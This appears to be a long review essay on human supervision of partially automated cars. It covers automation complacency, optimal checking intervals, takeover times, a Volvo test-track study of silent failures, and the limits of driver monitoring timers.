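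*Automation-induced monitoring inefficiency* (Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, 1997) tested whether people would miss fewer failures if the automated task was directly in front of them. The gauges had been off to one side in earlier experiments, so this study moved them to the centre of the display. Of the 12 participants, none of them pilots, six had automation that caught a constant 87.5% of malfunctions, and six had automation that alternated between two levels of reliability. Monitoring was again poor when reliability was constant, but not when it varied. The groups were tiny, but the result suggests that moving a display into a driver's line of sight may not fix inattention.

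A machine that fails at least twice every ten minutes is still a poor model for a car, which fails much less often. In 1996, Robert Molloy and Parasuraman ran a more realistic simulation in which the automation failed only once in a session. Many people who also had other tasks to do missed the failure, and people were more likely to miss it late in the session than early.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey conclude that complacency affects experts as well as novices and that simple practice does not overcome it.

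Ordinary learning may be enough to explain these findings, without assuming that operators are smug. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) describes a computer model based on networks of simple connected units, which learn by strengthening or weakening their connections. The model reproduces the basic effect, the benefit of variable reliability, and the benefit of handing control back to the operator from time to time.

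### More automation and better automation

A machine can improve by failing less often or by doing more of the work. The gauge experiments varied only how often it failed. In 2014, Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments that had varied the degree of automation, meaning how much of a task the machine does. A machine at the low end only gathers and interprets information, while one at the high end also chooses an action and carries it out.

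With more automation, people performed better and had a lighter workload as long as everything worked. When the automation failed, they performed worse and knew less about what was going on. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. The losses were most likely when the machine selected actions as well as analysing information. A display that only highlights the van for the driver would therefore be safer in this respect than her car, which steers and brakes for her.

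Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning doubted that this trade-off exists in real work. They studied licensed operators in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room and did not find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the degree of automation had made no difference in that study, so it was not a proper test of the lumberjack effect. The reply is reasonable, since people lose nothing when automation fails if it wasn't helping them. But it doesn't explain why a pattern that appears across 18 experiments did not appear in the simulated control room. Nuclear operators work in crews and train regularly, and perhaps that protects them. If so, airline pilots, who also work in crews and train regularly, would be better protected than motorists.

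### How often is often enough?

All of this assumes that we can recognise complacency. NASA's coding manual for aviation incidents defined it in the 1970s as self-satisfaction that leads to a lack of vigilance. Complacency can also be defined as checking less often than failures warrant. This definition avoids referring to the supervisor's state of mind, but it still implies that there is a right amount of checking.

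Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that missing a failure doesn't show that a supervisor was complacent. A supervisor with several things to watch can't look at all of them at once, so she will sometimes miss a failure even if she divides her attention perfectly. To show complacency, researchers would have to know how often she should have looked and find that she looked less often. *Complacency*, a post by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, quotes their complaint that "so-called complacent behaviour may rather be the fault of poor systems design".

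Dekker and Hollnagel (2004), in *Human factors and folk models*, go further and use complacency as their main example of a folk model, an everyday idea that passes for a scientific one. They argue that it replaces one label with another instead of breaking the problem into things researchers can measure. It also can't be falsified, because an operator who misses a failure is judged complacent and one who catches it is not. They want researchers to study what people do instead of inferring states of mind. Twenty years later, in *The ironies of human factors*, they trace the habit of treating people as machine components back to the eighteenth-century philosopher La Mettrie.

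According to Aerossurance, Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch classified accidents and near misses involving track workers back to 2005, and "complacency and over familiarity" came up in 75% of them. A label that fits three-quarters of cases doesn't explain much. In one near miss in 2015, a team walked back along a line while trains were still running, as they had done without trouble earlier that day. They called this complacency themselves, but they could equally have concluded from the earlier walk that it was safe. The safety consultant Gemma Innes-Jones suggests asking instead whether people failed to perceive a risk or perceived it and accepted it, which gives investigators two different things to look for.

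### The case for looking less

A small calculation shows why it can be sensible to check a better machine less often. Suppose an operator checks a tank every *T* minutes, and failures occur at a rate of *r* per minute. Each check causes a loss of *c* because it takes her away from other work, and each minute that a failure goes undetected causes a loss of *L*.

Looking costs her *c*/*T* per minute on average. A failure is equally likely to begin at any point between two looks, so it goes undetected for *T*/2 minutes on average, and failures therefore cost her *rLT*/2 per minute. Her total cost per minute is

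*c*/*T* + *rLT*/2

If she looks more often, the first part rises and the second falls. The total is lowest when the two parts are equal, which happens when

*T* = √(2*c*/(*rL*))

Because of the square root, a hundredfold drop in failures makes the best interval between looks ten times longer. In the table below, each look carries a penalty of 1 unit, and each minute that a failure goes undetected carries a penalty of 4. The old machine fails once every 200 minutes, and the better one once every 20,000. Each row covers 10,000 minutes of work.

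| | Failures | Looks | Undetected minutes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old machine, a look every 10 minutes | 50 | 1,000 | 250 | 2,000 |
| Better machine, a look every 100 minutes | 0.5 | 100 | 25 | 200 |
| Better machine, a look every 10 minutes | 0.5 | 1,000 | 2.5 | 1,010 |

A drop in watching does not prove that anything has gone wrong. With the better machine, the operator makes 90% fewer checks and the average failure lasts 50 minutes instead of 5, so an investigator who arrived after a failure might well blame complacency. But failures are now rare enough that the plant has a tenth as many minutes of undetected failure as before, and if she had kept to her old routine, the overall cost would be five times as high.

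### When a failure becomes a crash within seconds

The formula assumes that discovering a problem late is better than never discovering it. That is true of a slowly leaking tank but not of a van in the lane, which is in view for only ten seconds. If the driver needs about four seconds to react and brake, a glance can help only during the first six, and it makes no difference how soon after that she looks.

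Suppose her old car fails to detect a stopped vehicle like this once every 1,000 miles. She looks up every six seconds and catches every failure in time. An update then makes these failures a hundred times rarer, and she follows the square-root rule by looking up once a minute. She now has a one in ten chance of looking up in time, so she will hit nine out of every ten vehicles the car fails to detect. She is less safe after the update, with about one crash every 111,000 miles instead of none.

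So the square-root rule gives the wrong answer when there is a deadline. Let *D* be the length of the useful window and *K* the cost of a crash. If she looks every *T* seconds, and *T* is longer than *D*, she catches a fraction *D*/*T* of the failures. Her cost per second is

*c*/*T* + *rK*(1 − *D*/*T*) = *rK* + (*c* − *rKD*)/*T*

If a glance causes less loss than it can be expected to prevent (*c* < *rKD*), the last term is negative, and she should make *T* as short as *D*. Looking more often would gain her nothing, since she already catches every failure. If a glance causes more loss than it prevents, she should not look at all. No interval in between, such as a glance every minute, makes sense. As long as watching is worthwhile, the best interval depends on the deadline and not on how often the machine fails.

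By a rough estimate, watching stays worthwhile until failures are very rare. Suppose each glance costs our driver one cent, or six dollars an hour at one glance every six seconds. If the car fails once per 100,000 miles, each glance has about a 1 in 880,000 chance of preventing a crash. Glancing is therefore worthwhile if a crash costs more than about $8,800, and driving into a stationary van on a motorway would surely cost more. If a crash costs $1 million, she should keep looking every six seconds until the car fails only once in about 11 million miles.

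It won't feel that way to her, because at 12,000 miles a year she would meet one such failure in about eight years, and all her other glances would show her a car that was doing fine. Moray and Inagaki's suspicion of the design seems even more justified here than in their own setting, because the design depends on hundreds of glances an hour for years, and almost none of them will matter. But their defence of the operator who looks less often does not apply to her, because even if she has good reasons to look once a minute, she would still hit the van.

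The deadline may also explain a result that seems to conflict with the square-root rule. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best way to divide attention in a flight simulation with one automated task, and finds that it is the same however reliable the automation is. If faults in that simulation cleared themselves after ten seconds, as in the 1993 experiment, a late look would be useless there too.

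The researchers applied the model to earlier data and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation had monitored less efficiently than the others. But these people became more efficient over time, which the researchers consider inconsistent with complacency. That is a fair point against the idea that supervisors simply become careless, though a supervisor can improve steadily and still check the machine too seldom.

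### Parasuraman and Manzey's reply

In their 2010 review, Parasuraman and Manzey accepted that researchers need a standard for how much monitoring is enough. They proposed using the term "complacency" only when a person monitors an automated system less than the standard requires and the system's performance suffers as a result.

They also pointed out that a standard for how much someone should check is sometimes available. In an experiment published in 2008, Elin Bahner and colleagues had people run a simulated life-support system with an aid that diagnosed faults. The researchers knew exactly which readings someone had to check to confirm each diagnosis, and participants checked fewer than required. Those who had seen the aid make mistakes during training checked more, but still not all of them.

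Researchers can also compare people's performance with automation to their own performance without it. In the gauge experiment, both groups detected malfunctions at similar, high rates when they did all three jobs by hand during practice, so they were capable of catching the failures they later missed. This answers the charge that the theory can't be wrong, because if people had done just as well with automation, there would have been no effect to explain. But the comparison doesn't show that they were wrong to shift their attention, since the researchers had told them to put the other jobs first.

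The reply works for a diagnosis with a fixed list of readings, but driving has no such list. Cabrall (2019), in *Human Factors of Monitoring Driving Automation*, reviewed how researchers had turned driving into a vigilance task and found no agreed definition of what a driver should look for, what she can ignore, or how she should respond. He also points out that driving does not require full-time, undivided attention. He therefore treats vigilance as a relationship between driver and scene, so a glance every few seconds could be enough on an empty road but too little near a junction.

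Cabrall still expects supervising automation to be harder than ordinary driving in this respect. The signals are rare, and the supervisor doesn't know when or where they will appear but must respond quickly after a long, monotonous wait. In the laboratory, vigilance tends to decline under these conditions.

### Drivers on real roads

The most encouraging road data come from a 2019 MIT study by Lex Fridman and colleagues of drivers of 21 Teslas, who had covered about 323,000 miles, roughly a third of them on Autopilot. The researchers examined thousands of occasions on which drivers took back control and concluded that the drivers had remained functionally vigilant, meaning they noticed trouble and responded in time. The drivers used the system every day, and their trust had apparently not stopped them from supervising it.

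This finding may not generalise. The drivers were early adopters who knew that cameras were recording them. When they took over, they had already noticed something, so those moments are less useful for learning what drivers overlooked. Most importantly, Autopilot at that time got into tricky situations about every ten miles. Drivers who have to take over several times on a long trip are constantly reminded to watch the car. A driver whose car fails once in eight years gets far fewer reminders, so the finding may not hold as the car improves.

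In another MIT study, published in 2021, Alberto Morando and colleagues examined where Tesla drivers looked before and after 290 moments when they switched Autopilot off. Drivers looked at the road less before switching it off than afterwards, when they were driving by hand. They also did not make up for their glances away by looking ahead for longer in between. This can be consistent with the 2019 result, since a driver may look away more and still respond in time to most events. Drivers may also switch Autopilot off because the road ahead has become more demanding, and that alone would make them look at it more.

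A month-long trial by Ian Reagan and colleagues at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety and MIT, also published in 2021, found evidence that disengagement grows with use. They lent cars to 20 volunteers, ten of whom had a Volvo that could steer within its lane as well as keep its distance. By the end of the month, the Volvo drivers were more than twice as likely as at the start to show signs of disengagement while using the system, such as handling a phone or taking both hands off the wheel. The sample was small, and drivers with their hands off the wheel may still be watching the road. But the trial followed the same people over time, and their behavior changed as they got used to the car, even though the car itself did not improve.

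People can watch a machine less because it has got better or because they have used it for longer. A good machine also gives them longer uninterrupted stretches in which to get used to it. None of these road studies followed the same drivers while their car became more reliable, so none separates the two causes.

### Recent simulator studies

*The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes* (Cai, Demir and colleagues, 2026) cites two earlier findings consistent with the trial. Pipkorn and colleagues found that drivers directed 41.2% of their gaze at the road during automated driving and 75.4% during manual driving. Llaneras and colleagues found that people paid less attention to the road when several kinds of automation worked together than when they used a simpler system.

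Many such studies give people something else to do, such as a game or a text to read, but Cai and colleagues gave their 34 drivers no side tasks. The drivers sat in a real Peugeot 308 in front of a panoramic screen, in a simulation of a Level 3 car. They consistently kept their eyes on the road when driving by hand. When the car drove, even without a side task, they looked for long periods at a tablet that showed the speed limit, the type of road, hazards ahead and how well the car could perceive its surroundings. However, a Level 3 car doesn't require people to watch the road while it is driving.

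Jeevanandam and Jain (2025), in *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance*, studied when people choose to let a car drive itself. Sixteen people drove through a simulated city with construction zones and could switch the automation on or off as they liked. The automation never made a mistake, but nobody told them that. At red lights and stop signs, they rated their trust, their mental workload and the risk of an accident from 0 to 100.

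The researchers then fitted a separate model to each person, in which the person uses the automation if their trust is high enough, their perceived risk is low enough, or their workload is high enough, with a threshold for each. For most participants, trust, perceived risk or both accounted for the switching. Workload mattered for only one participant, probably because participants had no other task. The model has 12 parameters and fitted well for several participants but not all, so the details are uncertain. The effect of perceived risk is consistent with people weighing how bad a failure might be for them, as Innes-Jones suggests and as the calculation above assumes. But this study was about switching the system on and off, and people may weigh things differently when they decide whether to look up. The researchers also recorded eye movements but did not analyse them in this paper.

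Perceived risk is a poor guide for our driver in any case, because nothing looks risky until the van appears.

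## Whether a person can take over in time

Suppose our driver is looking at the road when the van comes into view. She still has to realise that her car will not brake, and then act. Researchers have timed takeovers in well over a hundred experiments, mostly by sounding an alarm in a driving simulator and measuring how long people take to touch the controls. They usually take two or three seconds. Our driver has ten, but she gets no alarm, and touching the controls is only one step in taking over.

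### The steps of a takeover

A driver who takes over has to notice that something is wrong, look at the road, understand the scene, choose what to do, act, and regain stable control of the car. These steps overlap, and drivers may grab the wheel before they know why they need to. Researchers can measure some steps much better than others.

| Step | Usual measure | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Time until the eyes leave the phone or tablet | Whether she knows what the alarm is about |
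| Look up | Time until the eyes reach the road | Whether she takes in what is there |
| Understand | No direct measure | Nearly everything |
| Choose | Mirror checks, as a clue | Whether she chose well |
| Act | Time until the hands reach the wheel, or until she first steers or brakes | Whether the action was the right one |
| Regain stable control | Steadiness of steering and lane position, distance from obstacles | Whether she would cope with a second hazard |

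Takeover time usually means the time from the takeover request, or from the first sign of danger, to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a review of 100 papers, reports that researchers commonly count an input as deliberate when the driver turns the steering wheel more than 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal beyond 10%. Some studies instead measure the time until the driver's hands reach the wheel. The review rejects that definition, partly because people take about the same time to get their hands and feet into position whatever the scenario. The movement is largely a reflex, so it is poor evidence that the driver has understood the situation.

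A driver may deliberately take back control before she has fully recovered her attention. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues had 20 people answer trivia questions on a tablet while a simulated car drove itself. When a warning came, they took control after 4.1 seconds on average. But it often took them more than 20 seconds to look at the road ahead as much as drivers normally do, and their steering took up to 30 seconds to settle. The researchers conclude that for 15 to 25 seconds a driver may be in control of the car and still miss a hazard.

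That gap is probably overstated. The researchers averaged each person's gaze over the previous 17 seconds and counted her as recovered when she had spent 70% of that time looking ahead. Someone who had been staring at the tablet would need about 12 seconds to reach 70%, even if she looked only at the road after the warning. The simulation also contained no emergency during the gap, so nobody knows whether these drivers would have missed one. The steering results still suggest that there is a gap, which takeover time does not include.

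Pipkorn (2020) points out in *The automation effect*, a thesis from Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, that a driver who spends longer preparing also has less time for the manoeuvre, because she has to start it closer to the obstacle. She may swerve violently because she is late, even if automation has not dulled her judgement.

### Two or three seconds on average

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest summary of takeover times, combining 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The average takeover time across 520 experimental conditions was 2.72 seconds, but the averages for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

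Much of this range comes from what the researchers asked people to do. In one of the fastest studies, participants had to brake when they saw a bright red stop sign, which took them 0.87 seconds. In the slowest, participants had a 60-second countdown and used about 20 seconds of it.

Zhang and colleagues also compared pairs of conditions within the same study, which gives a better idea of what causes the differences:

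| Change in conditions | Effect on average takeover time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| A longer time budget | +1.35 |
| Holding a phone or other device | +1.33 |
| Eyes closed beforehand* | +1.19 |
| Other traffic* | +0.49 |
| A visual task with the hands free | +0.29 |
| A takeover request, compared with none | −0.58 |
| A second takeover, compared with the first | −1.00 |
| A request by sound or vibration, compared with a purely visual one* | −1.41 |

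\* Five or fewer studies.

The time budget is the time from a takeover request, or the first visible sign of trouble, until it is too late to act. People take over more slowly when they have a larger time budget. Average takeover times were 2.25 seconds in urgent conditions and 3.95 seconds in the least urgent ones. Takeover time therefore depends on how willing people are to hurry as well as on how fast they can be, so it isn't a fixed human limit.

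Drivers who take over quickly can still do it badly, so takeover time alone can mislead a designer deciding how much warning to give. In a 2013 experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers with five seconds to avoid an obstacle responded after 2.1 seconds, and those with seven seconds responded after 2.9. The group with five seconds braked more often and had less time to check their blind spots.

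People were a full second faster when they had already taken over once in the experiment, which matters when applying these numbers to real roads. Many simulator studies ask each person to take over several times within an hour, but our driver may go years between emergencies, so her time for this van will be that of a first takeover.

Holding a device slows a takeover much more than a hands-free task does, probably because people have to put the device down. Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age. Only five of the 129 studies used a real car. Liang and colleagues mention 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers that averaged only 1.14 seconds, but those drivers were presumably testing the cars and expecting trouble.

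### Why the average is the wrong number

Takeover times have a long tail of slow responses. Nobody can respond in much less than a second, but there is no upper limit on how long a response can take. In the studies that reported both the mean and the median, the mean was about 12% higher because a few slow people pulled it up.

If we assume that individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common shape for response times, that 12% is enough to work out roughly how many people are still to act at each moment. With a mean of 2.72 seconds, it gives:

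| Seconds after the request | Drivers who have not yet acted |
|---|---|
| 2.7 | 40% |
| 5 | 7% |
| 7 | 1.4% |
| 10 | 0.2% |

If a car allowed exactly the average time, 40% of drivers would not have begun to respond when it ran out. Far fewer would be late with seven seconds, the time budget that experimenters have used most. But if 100,000 drivers each received one request a month, about 1,400 of them would still have done nothing after seven seconds. The others would have started, but they would also need time to finish.

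Conditions that slow the average driver slow the slowest drivers more. Zhang and colleagues found a strong correlation (0.82) between the average time drivers took to take over in a condition and the spread around that average. The averages were 2.5 seconds in conditions without a handheld device and 3.6 seconds in conditions with one. If the distribution of times keeps its shape, the slowest one in twenty drivers would take at least 5 seconds without a device and at least 7 with one. The device would then delay these drivers by about two seconds, while a designer who looked only at the averages would expect a delay of about one.

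The slowest drivers matter most to a safety engineer, and they could be slower than the curve suggests, because it describes only people who are awake and understand the request. It doesn't cover a driver who has fallen asleep or who thinks the alarm is about her seat belt. Martens and Zhang, who both worked on the meta-analysis, warn in their lecture slides *Transition from automated to manual driving* (2020) that individuals could have been much slower than the averages used in that analysis. They also describe collisions as outliers in the distribution.

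Liang and colleagues conclude that no fixed time budget suits everyone. The studies they reviewed recommend 5 to 15 seconds, depending on the speed, the traffic and how the researchers defined a good takeover. A very early request is also risky, because a driver who looks up and sees nothing wrong may treat it as a false alarm.

### Google's five to seventeen seconds

Google explained in 2015 why it had given up on shared driving, and cited studies in which people needed five to eight seconds, or up to 17, to regain control. Both figures are well above the average in the meta-analysis.

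The higher figure matches a test-track study that NHTSA had funded and published that August. Schwarz and colleagues report that people in that study took an average of 17 seconds to respond to a staged alert, which first told them to prepare for manual control and then became more insistent in three further steps. The alert included a countdown, so they had little reason to rush. When people in the same study were told to take over at once, they took 2.3 seconds, or 2.1 if there was a visible threat. Schwarz and colleagues saw similar behaviour in their own simulator. When a motorway exit was coming up and the car gave three warnings ten seconds apart, the largest group waited for the third warning and took over after about 22 seconds.

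The lower figure looks like the time drivers were given to take over in experiments of that period. In 2015, for example, Brian Mok and colleagues gave people two, five or eight seconds and recommended five. If Google's figure came from work like this, it is the time drivers had, and they will have touched the controls sooner.

So neither number shows that people need that long to respond to an emergency. Both may even underestimate how long it takes to be driving properly again. In a 2014 simulator study by Natasha Merat and colleagues, drivers took around 15 seconds to regain control and up to 40 seconds to stabilise the car completely. Google was right to worry about drivers who had lost track of the traffic, but that problem can't be reduced to a single number of seconds.

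### An object in the lane after thirty minutes

All these times are measured from a request or an obvious event. In a silent failure, the driver gets neither and has to decide for herself that she needs to intervene. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) studied how well people do this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers. All the researchers worked for Volvo Cars.

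The main result concerns the 76 drivers in the second and third experiments. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) later reviewed the video of these drivers second by second in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation*. Each participant sat at the wheel of a Volvo XC90 that appeared to drive itself but was controlled by a safety driver in the back seat. For 30 minutes, the car followed another Volvo almost perfectly at up to 70 km/h along an otherwise empty track.

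The researchers did a lot to keep people alert. They told all the participants to supervise the car continuously and to steer or brake whenever necessary. They also explained what the car could not handle, including objects in the lane. Sixteen people read this information, and the other 60 had more thorough classroom training. When someone looked away for too long or too often, a warning appeared on the dashboard, and anyone who ignored it got stronger warnings, including sounds.

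Then the car came over a crest, and the driver could see something in her lane about 200 metres, or 11 seconds, ahead. The object was a garbage bag for some drivers and a stationary inflatable car for others. Three seconds later, the vehicle in front hid it again. That vehicle then swerved out of the lane, leaving the object fully visible about two and a half seconds before the car would reach it. The automation did not brake, steer away or give a warning.

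Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object, though with so few people the true rate could be anywhere from about 19% to 39%. The reminders had kept people watching the road, and all but one of the 76 had their eyes on it throughout the last two seconds. None of the 21 who hit the object braked. By impact, about two-thirds of them had a hand on the wheel, and only about half had started to steer.

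After the event, the drivers rated on a seven-point scale how far they had trusted the car to handle it:

| Trust in the car to handle the object | Drivers | Crashed |
|---|---|---|
| High | 46 | 21 |
| Medium | 4 | 0 |
| Low | 26 | 0 |

Nearly half of the people with high trust crashed, and nobody else did. Of those who crashed, 95% said they had expected the car to act, although the researchers had told them it would not.

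Drivers rated their trust after they had hit or avoided the object, which weakens the ratings as evidence. A driver who has just hit a bag without braking may infer that she trusted the car, and one who has swerved may infer that he didn't. Trust also can't fully explain who crashed, because 25 people who reported high trust avoided the object.

Participants may also not have behaved as they would on a road. With a test leader sitting behind them, they may have relied on Volvo as well as on the car, assuming that nobody would let them crash. A willingness to drive over a garbage bag, which can be sensible, probably doesn't explain the crashes, because people hit the inflatable car about as often (8 of 30, compared with 13 of 46 for the bag).

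### Waiting for the car to brake

Pipkorn and colleagues looked for each driver's first sign of surprise, such as a change of expression or posture. It typically came about seven and a half seconds before the driver reached the object, with little difference between the high-trust and low-trust groups, so the drivers who crashed had not simply failed to notice it. But drivers with low trust typically began to steer 1.9 seconds before reaching the object, while those with high trust began 1.1 seconds before, a difference of about 16 metres at 70 km/h.

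The researchers explain this with a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what it is about to see and responds when the prediction fails. An object in the road appears to grow as the car approaches, which psychologists call looming. A driver brakes when the object looms more than she is willing to accept. If she expects the car to brake by itself, she will accept more looming because she is waiting for the car to respond first.

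A rough calculation shows how much time this can use up. At 70 km/h, a car that brakes firmly, at 5 metres per second squared, must start braking 38 metres, or 1.9 seconds, from an object to stop before hitting it. A car that brakes at 8, near the limit on a dry road, can wait until it is 24 metres, or 1.2 seconds, away. Until then, a car that is about to brake can behave exactly like one that has detected nothing. The match with the drivers' steering times may be a coincidence, but drivers with high trust acted at about the moment when even the hardest braking could no longer have prevented a collision.

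Our driver is going faster, at 30 metres a second. A car braking firmly from that speed needs 90 metres to stop, so for the first seven of her ten seconds she would see nothing to distinguish her car from a working one. If she then took two seconds to react, she would be 30 metres from the van and unable to stop in time. Ten seconds would have been plenty if she had known from the start that the car would not brake.

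Driving simulators show a similar delay. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared people driving manually with people supervising the automation. In all three events where a hazard developed, the supervisors made their first relevant manoeuvre later and came closer to a collision. The study found no reliable difference in how soon the two groups first looked at the hazards.

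This is a problem for attempts to solve inattention by making people look. It also fits the calibration view better than the erosion view, since drivers who had the right expectations of the car responded well after the same 30 minutes. But these drivers had been told about this limit, and many still expected the car to act. Victor and colleagues conclude that a car should either not depend on the driver at all or make it unmistakable that it is only assisting.

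A request to take over seems to help. In a second test-track experiment in Pipkorn's thesis, the drivers were free to stop watching, and the car prompted them to take over shortly before the hazard became visible. Everyone took over and nobody crashed. They drove much as they did after driving manually. The automation had run for less than 15 minutes, so the two experiments are not strictly comparable. Our driver's car also can't issue a request for a van it hasn't detected.

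### Hands on the wheel

European rules expect the driver of a car like this to keep their hands on the wheel. To test whether this saves time in taking over, the Volvo researchers required 30 of the drivers to hold the wheel and reminded them if they let go for more than five seconds. Nine of these 30 crashed (30%), compared with 12 of the 46 who were free to let go (26%).

In the experiment that assigned 30 people to each condition, drivers holding the wheel typically started to steer 1.3 seconds before reaching the object, and the others 1.6 seconds before. The rule is meant to make drivers steer sooner, but those holding the wheel steered slightly later, although the difference was not statistically significant. This would make sense if the drivers were waiting for the car to react. Moving a hand to the wheel takes a fraction of a second, and the people who crashed had already lost several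 seconds.

The rule may still be useful in other situations. If a car suddenly steers the wrong way, a driver holding the wheel may resist by reflex. Pipkorn and colleagues mention an experiment in which a car silently drifted out of its lane. Drivers coped better when anyone who had ignored the car's reminders to look up had to put their hands on the wheel. Keeping both hands on the wheel also makes texting harder.

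### Training people to expect more or less

If expectations decide whether people act, changing them in advance should change how people respond. Researchers at the Virginia Tech Transportation Institute tested this with 96 drivers in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance* (Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin, 2021). They modified an Infiniti so that its steering assistance could be either good or mediocre. Half the drivers received training that described the assistance accurately, and the rest were told it was better or worse than it was.

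They drove on public roads and then on a test track, where the researchers asked them to text, watch a video or just drive. Halfway through the track session, either the car left its lane or a vehicle ahead moved aside and revealed a much slower one.

The study found no effect of either the training or the car's real capability on how fast people responded. But it had only about 12 people for each combination of training, car and event, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect. Beforehand, on public roads, people whose training had described the car as highly capable were more likely to take their hands off the wheel, whether or not that description was true.

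When the slow vehicle appeared, several drivers in every group left the braking to the cruise control, including drivers whose training had led them to expect little of the steering. These drivers may have learned to distrust the steering but still trusted the cruise control, because their training concerned steering and this event called for braking.

The surprise had more effect than the training. Afterwards, people in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more than before, but their stated trust, which was already high, did not change significantly. Ayoub and colleagues found the reverse with video clips, where stated trust changed quickly but choices did not. People may learn something from being in a car that leaves its lane that they do not learn from watching one on a screen.

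### Takeovers in everyday driving

On real roads, drivers often take over from Level 2 cars, usually without any request. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers from 364 drivers and 99 car models. Each 20-second recording shows the road, the car's movements and the driver's inputs, and is centred on the moment the automation switched off. They excluded takeovers that led straight to a turn, a lane change or a stop at a light, and studied the remaining 6,206.

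Takeover time is usually measured from an alarm, which these recordings don't have, but they do show the order of events. In 65.6% of the takeovers that involved braking or steering, the driver began to act before the automation switched off, so measuring from the switch-off would miss the start of most of these takeovers.

They also confirm that a takeover continues after the driver has control. In 2,031 cases, the car was still closing on a vehicle ahead at the moment of the switch. The time to collision is how long the two would take to meet if neither changed speed. In 78.5% of these cases, it fell lower in the five seconds after the switch than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, it reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the switch on average.

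The drivers took over because the gap was closing, and a car needs time to slow down after someone brakes, so it would be wrong to conclude that they made things worse. The recordings can't show what the automation would have done if the drivers had left it alone. But given the 1.2-second figure, a driver who takes over one second before reaching the van will probably hit it.

Wang and Zhou also fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then applied it to the seconds before they took over. Drivers were more likely to take over when the vehicle ahead loomed more than it would have if they had been braking as the model predicted. They seem to compare the car's driving with their own, which is a sensible way to supervise it. This works well if the car starts to behave differently from a human while there is still time to take over, as it often does in slow-moving traffic. At motorway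 speed, our driver may not see a difference until very late.

Routine takeovers are a poor guide to emergencies, partly because many of them are not responses to danger. In interviews for *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements*, some drivers said they had switched the system off by accident while trying to show the car that their hands were on the wheel. Others said it had switched itself off because they weren't paying attention. The people in Wang and Zhou's data are also unusual, since many of them contributed recordings from openpilot, the add-on software that Yang and colleagues used to check lane displays.

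Most importantly, a collection of takeovers leaves out drivers who never took over. If drivers failed to respond to one dangerous situation in a hundred, researchers who searched the logs for moments when the automation switched off would find only the 99 in which the driver responded. The MIT study of Autopilot drivers has the same limitation. Ten of the 21 drivers who crashed on the Volvo track neither steered nor braked, so on a real road their cars would have recorded no takeover before the impact. Researchers have to start from crashes to find such drivers.

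## Whether monitoring the supervisor's attention prevents crashes

Google's commuters apparently got no warning when they looked away from the road. Many cars that steer themselves now have a driver monitoring system, which uses sensors and software to estimate whether the driver is attentive and gives a warning if not. The enforcement view relies on these systems, but they can only detect where a driver's hands and eyes are.

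### What the sensors register

The oldest method measures torque, the twisting force on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the rim turns it slightly now and then, and if the car detects no force for a while, it prompts the driver to hold the wheel. The NTSB found that in the 2016 Florida crash, Autopilot was on for 37 minutes of the trip and detected force on the wheel for a total of 25 seconds. The sensor can't show what the driver was looking at during any of that time. Some newer steering wheels sense touch instead, so a light grip is enough.

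A camera facing the driver gives more direct evidence of attention. Software estimates which way her head is turned and, if the camera has a clear view of her eyes, where she is looking.

| What the car senses | What it can infer | What it cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Force on the wheel | Something is pulling on the wheel | Whether that is a hand or a weight |
| Touch | A hand is probably on the wheel | Where she is looking |
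| Head position | Which way she is facing | Whether her eyes have dropped to her lap |
| Gaze | The direction of her eyes | What she is looking at in that direction, and whether she takes it in |

None of these signals shows whether a driver is waiting for the car to brake by itself. A gaze camera would have rated nearly everyone who crashed on Volvo's test track as attentive.

Monitoring systems warn the driver when the signals have indicated inattention for a set time. In a 2022 Ford Mustang Mach-E with BlueCruise, Ford's system for hands-free driving on selected motorways, only looking through the windscreen counts as attention. After five seconds of looking elsewhere, the driver gets a message on the instrument panel and a chime. If she is already looking at the panel, the chime comes three seconds later. If she still doesn't look up, the car adds a continuous sound and a vibration, and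 finally brakes to walking pace or a stop. Some other cars also lock the driver out of the system for the rest of the trip.

The five-second count restarts whenever the camera detects the driver's eyes on the road for at least 0.2 seconds. She could look away for 4.9 seconds, glance up for 0.2, and repeat this without getting a warning. Her eyes would be off the road 96% of the time. In the ten seconds that the van is in view, she would look at the road for about 0.4 seconds.

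People can spot a lot in a brief glance, but mostly when they expect something. The NTSB cites laboratory experiments in which people detected sudden hazards in video clips shorter than half a second when half the clips contained one. When only 1% of clips contained a hazard, people who saw brief clips missed 57% of the hazards. A driver glancing up from her phone on a quiet motorway is much closer to the 1% condition.

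### Stricter timers in Europe, no standard in the United States

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, sets a tougher test. To earn its top ratings, a car must track the driver's eyes and warn her after she looks away for three seconds. It must also warn her when shorter glances away add up to ten seconds within any thirty-second period, and only a two-second look at the road resets the count. The car must also recognise a phone held near the top of the steering wheel.

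A driver could still get around these timers by repeatedly looking away for 2.9 seconds and back for two. She would look away 59% of the time, but while the van was in view she would look at the road for about four seconds, ten times as long as with Ford's timer. That would give her a reasonable chance of noticing the van.

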